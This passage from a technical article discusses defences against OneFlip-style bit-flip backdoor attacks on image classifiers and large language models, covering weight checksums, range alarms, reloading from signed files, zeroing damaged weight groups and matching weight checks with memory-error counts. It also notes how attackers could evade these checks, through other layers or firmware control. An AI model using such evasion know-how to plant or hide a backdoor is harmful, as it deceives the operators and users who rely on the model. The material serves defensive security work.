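Checking the final layer before every answer adds slightly less overhead than checking the whole model once a second. A single memory channel can typically move about 20 gigabytes a second, so even the most demanding of these schedules would use less than 2% of its bandwidth. A cryptographic hash could take several times as long as a simple checksum, but would still be practical for most of these schedules. The objection about overhead is therefore weak for a classifier of this size.

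Checking only the final layer would catch OneFlip as Li and colleagues describe it, but would leave more than 99% of the weights unchecked. An attacker who knew this could look for a target in another layer. A sensible compromise is to check the final layer before every answer and the rest in small portions, so that the whole model is checked every minute. This would take hardly more computation than checking the final layer alone.

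The objection is stronger for large language models. One with 14 billion 16-bit weights occupies 28 gigabytes, so checking them once would keep the same core busy for almost three seconds. Systems such as RADAR and SANAI's circuit avoid a separate read from memory by checking the weights as the model reads them to produce an answer.

### An alarm for unusually large weights

OneFlip has to make a weight fairly large, so a simpler check is to look for weights outside their original range. The system records the smallest and largest weights in each layer when the model loads, then later checks whether any weight falls outside those limits. If every weight in the final layer was originally between −1 and 1, the check would detect a change from 0.75 to 1.5. It would also detect all the flips Li and colleagues look for in such a layer, because those flips raise a weight above 1. It would miss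 the change from 0.75 to 1.5 if the layer already contained a weight larger than 1.5.

A range alarm stores only two numbers per layer, but it has to read every weight, as a checksum does. It therefore saves little, and a checksum catches every single-bit flip. The alarm is more useful when the weights change for legitimate reasons, such as continued fine-tuning. Each update changes the checksum, so the owner has to calculate a new reference value, but small updates will usually stay within the recorded range.

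The repair step in BARE-AI, by Rahaman and colleagues, is related, but it depends on the activation monitor to flag a layer first, so the tests provide little evidence about how well a simple range alarm would work against OneFlip.

The altered models that Li and colleagues released would make it easy to test whether the changed weight is larger than the largest final-layer weight in the original model. In one of them, the changed weight is about 1.71. The test wouldn't require flipping a bit in real memory.

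### Restoring the weights

When a check fails, the safest response is to stop using the model and reload it from a verified source, as Javaheripi and Koushanfar recommend. The system should verify the file's signature, copy the weights into memory and compare them with the reference value before it answers any more requests. A solid-state disk that reads 2 gigabytes a second would read the 346 megabytes of ViT-B-16 in less than 0.2 seconds.

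Reloading can take much longer on a small device that has to download a clean copy. For such cases, Li, Rakin and colleagues propose setting every weight in the damaged group to zero. In one test, ten bit flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.2%, and this repair brought it back to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights or 66.3% with groups of 128. The remaining loss is acceptable when the model would otherwise be useless. After a OneFlip attack, the same repair would remove the altered weight but could reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures by more than the attack did.

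Reloading the model doesn't repair the memory chip, so the attacker may be able to flip the same bit again if the operating system puts the model back in the same place. The owner should move the model to different memory, or preferably to another machine, and keep untrusted programs away from it.

The owner should also save the altered weights before overwriting them, because they may be the only evidence of the attack. Comparing them with the original file shows which bit changed. Each final-layer weight belongs to one class, so the bit's position also shows which class the attacker chose.

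If the server has kept its recent inputs, the owner can run every input received since the last successful check through the restored model. Most ordinary pictures will get the same answers as before, and any whose answers change are the most likely to contain the trigger. With a check every minute and 100 requests a second, the owner would have at most about 6,000 pictures to rerun.

### Combining weight checks with error counts

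On machines with error-correcting memory, a rising count of corrected errors can give an earlier warning than a weight check. The two signals together help to identify the problem:

| Memory errors | Weight check | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Passes | A failing chip, or an attacker searching for weak cells | Check more often and find out which programs share the machine |
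| Normal | Fails | Software has overwritten the weights, or the system did not record the errors | Save the altered weights, reload on another machine and investigate who had access |
| Rising | Fails | Some flips have got past error correction | Save the altered weights, reload on another machine and take the old one out of service |
| Not available | Fails | A bit flip in unprotected memory, or software has overwritten the weights | Save the altered weights, reload on another machine and investigate both possibilities |

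A check that finds the weights unchanged does not rule out an attack on other parts of the system, such as the GPUBreach attack on a software library. The owner also needs to check the program code and its libraries.

An attacker who controls the machine's firmware could also alter the checking program or its reference value. The check then has to run outside the software the attacker controls, for example in a separate circuit with its own secret key. An owner without such hardware could use the comparison of class scores described earlier, with a second machine's scores as the reference.
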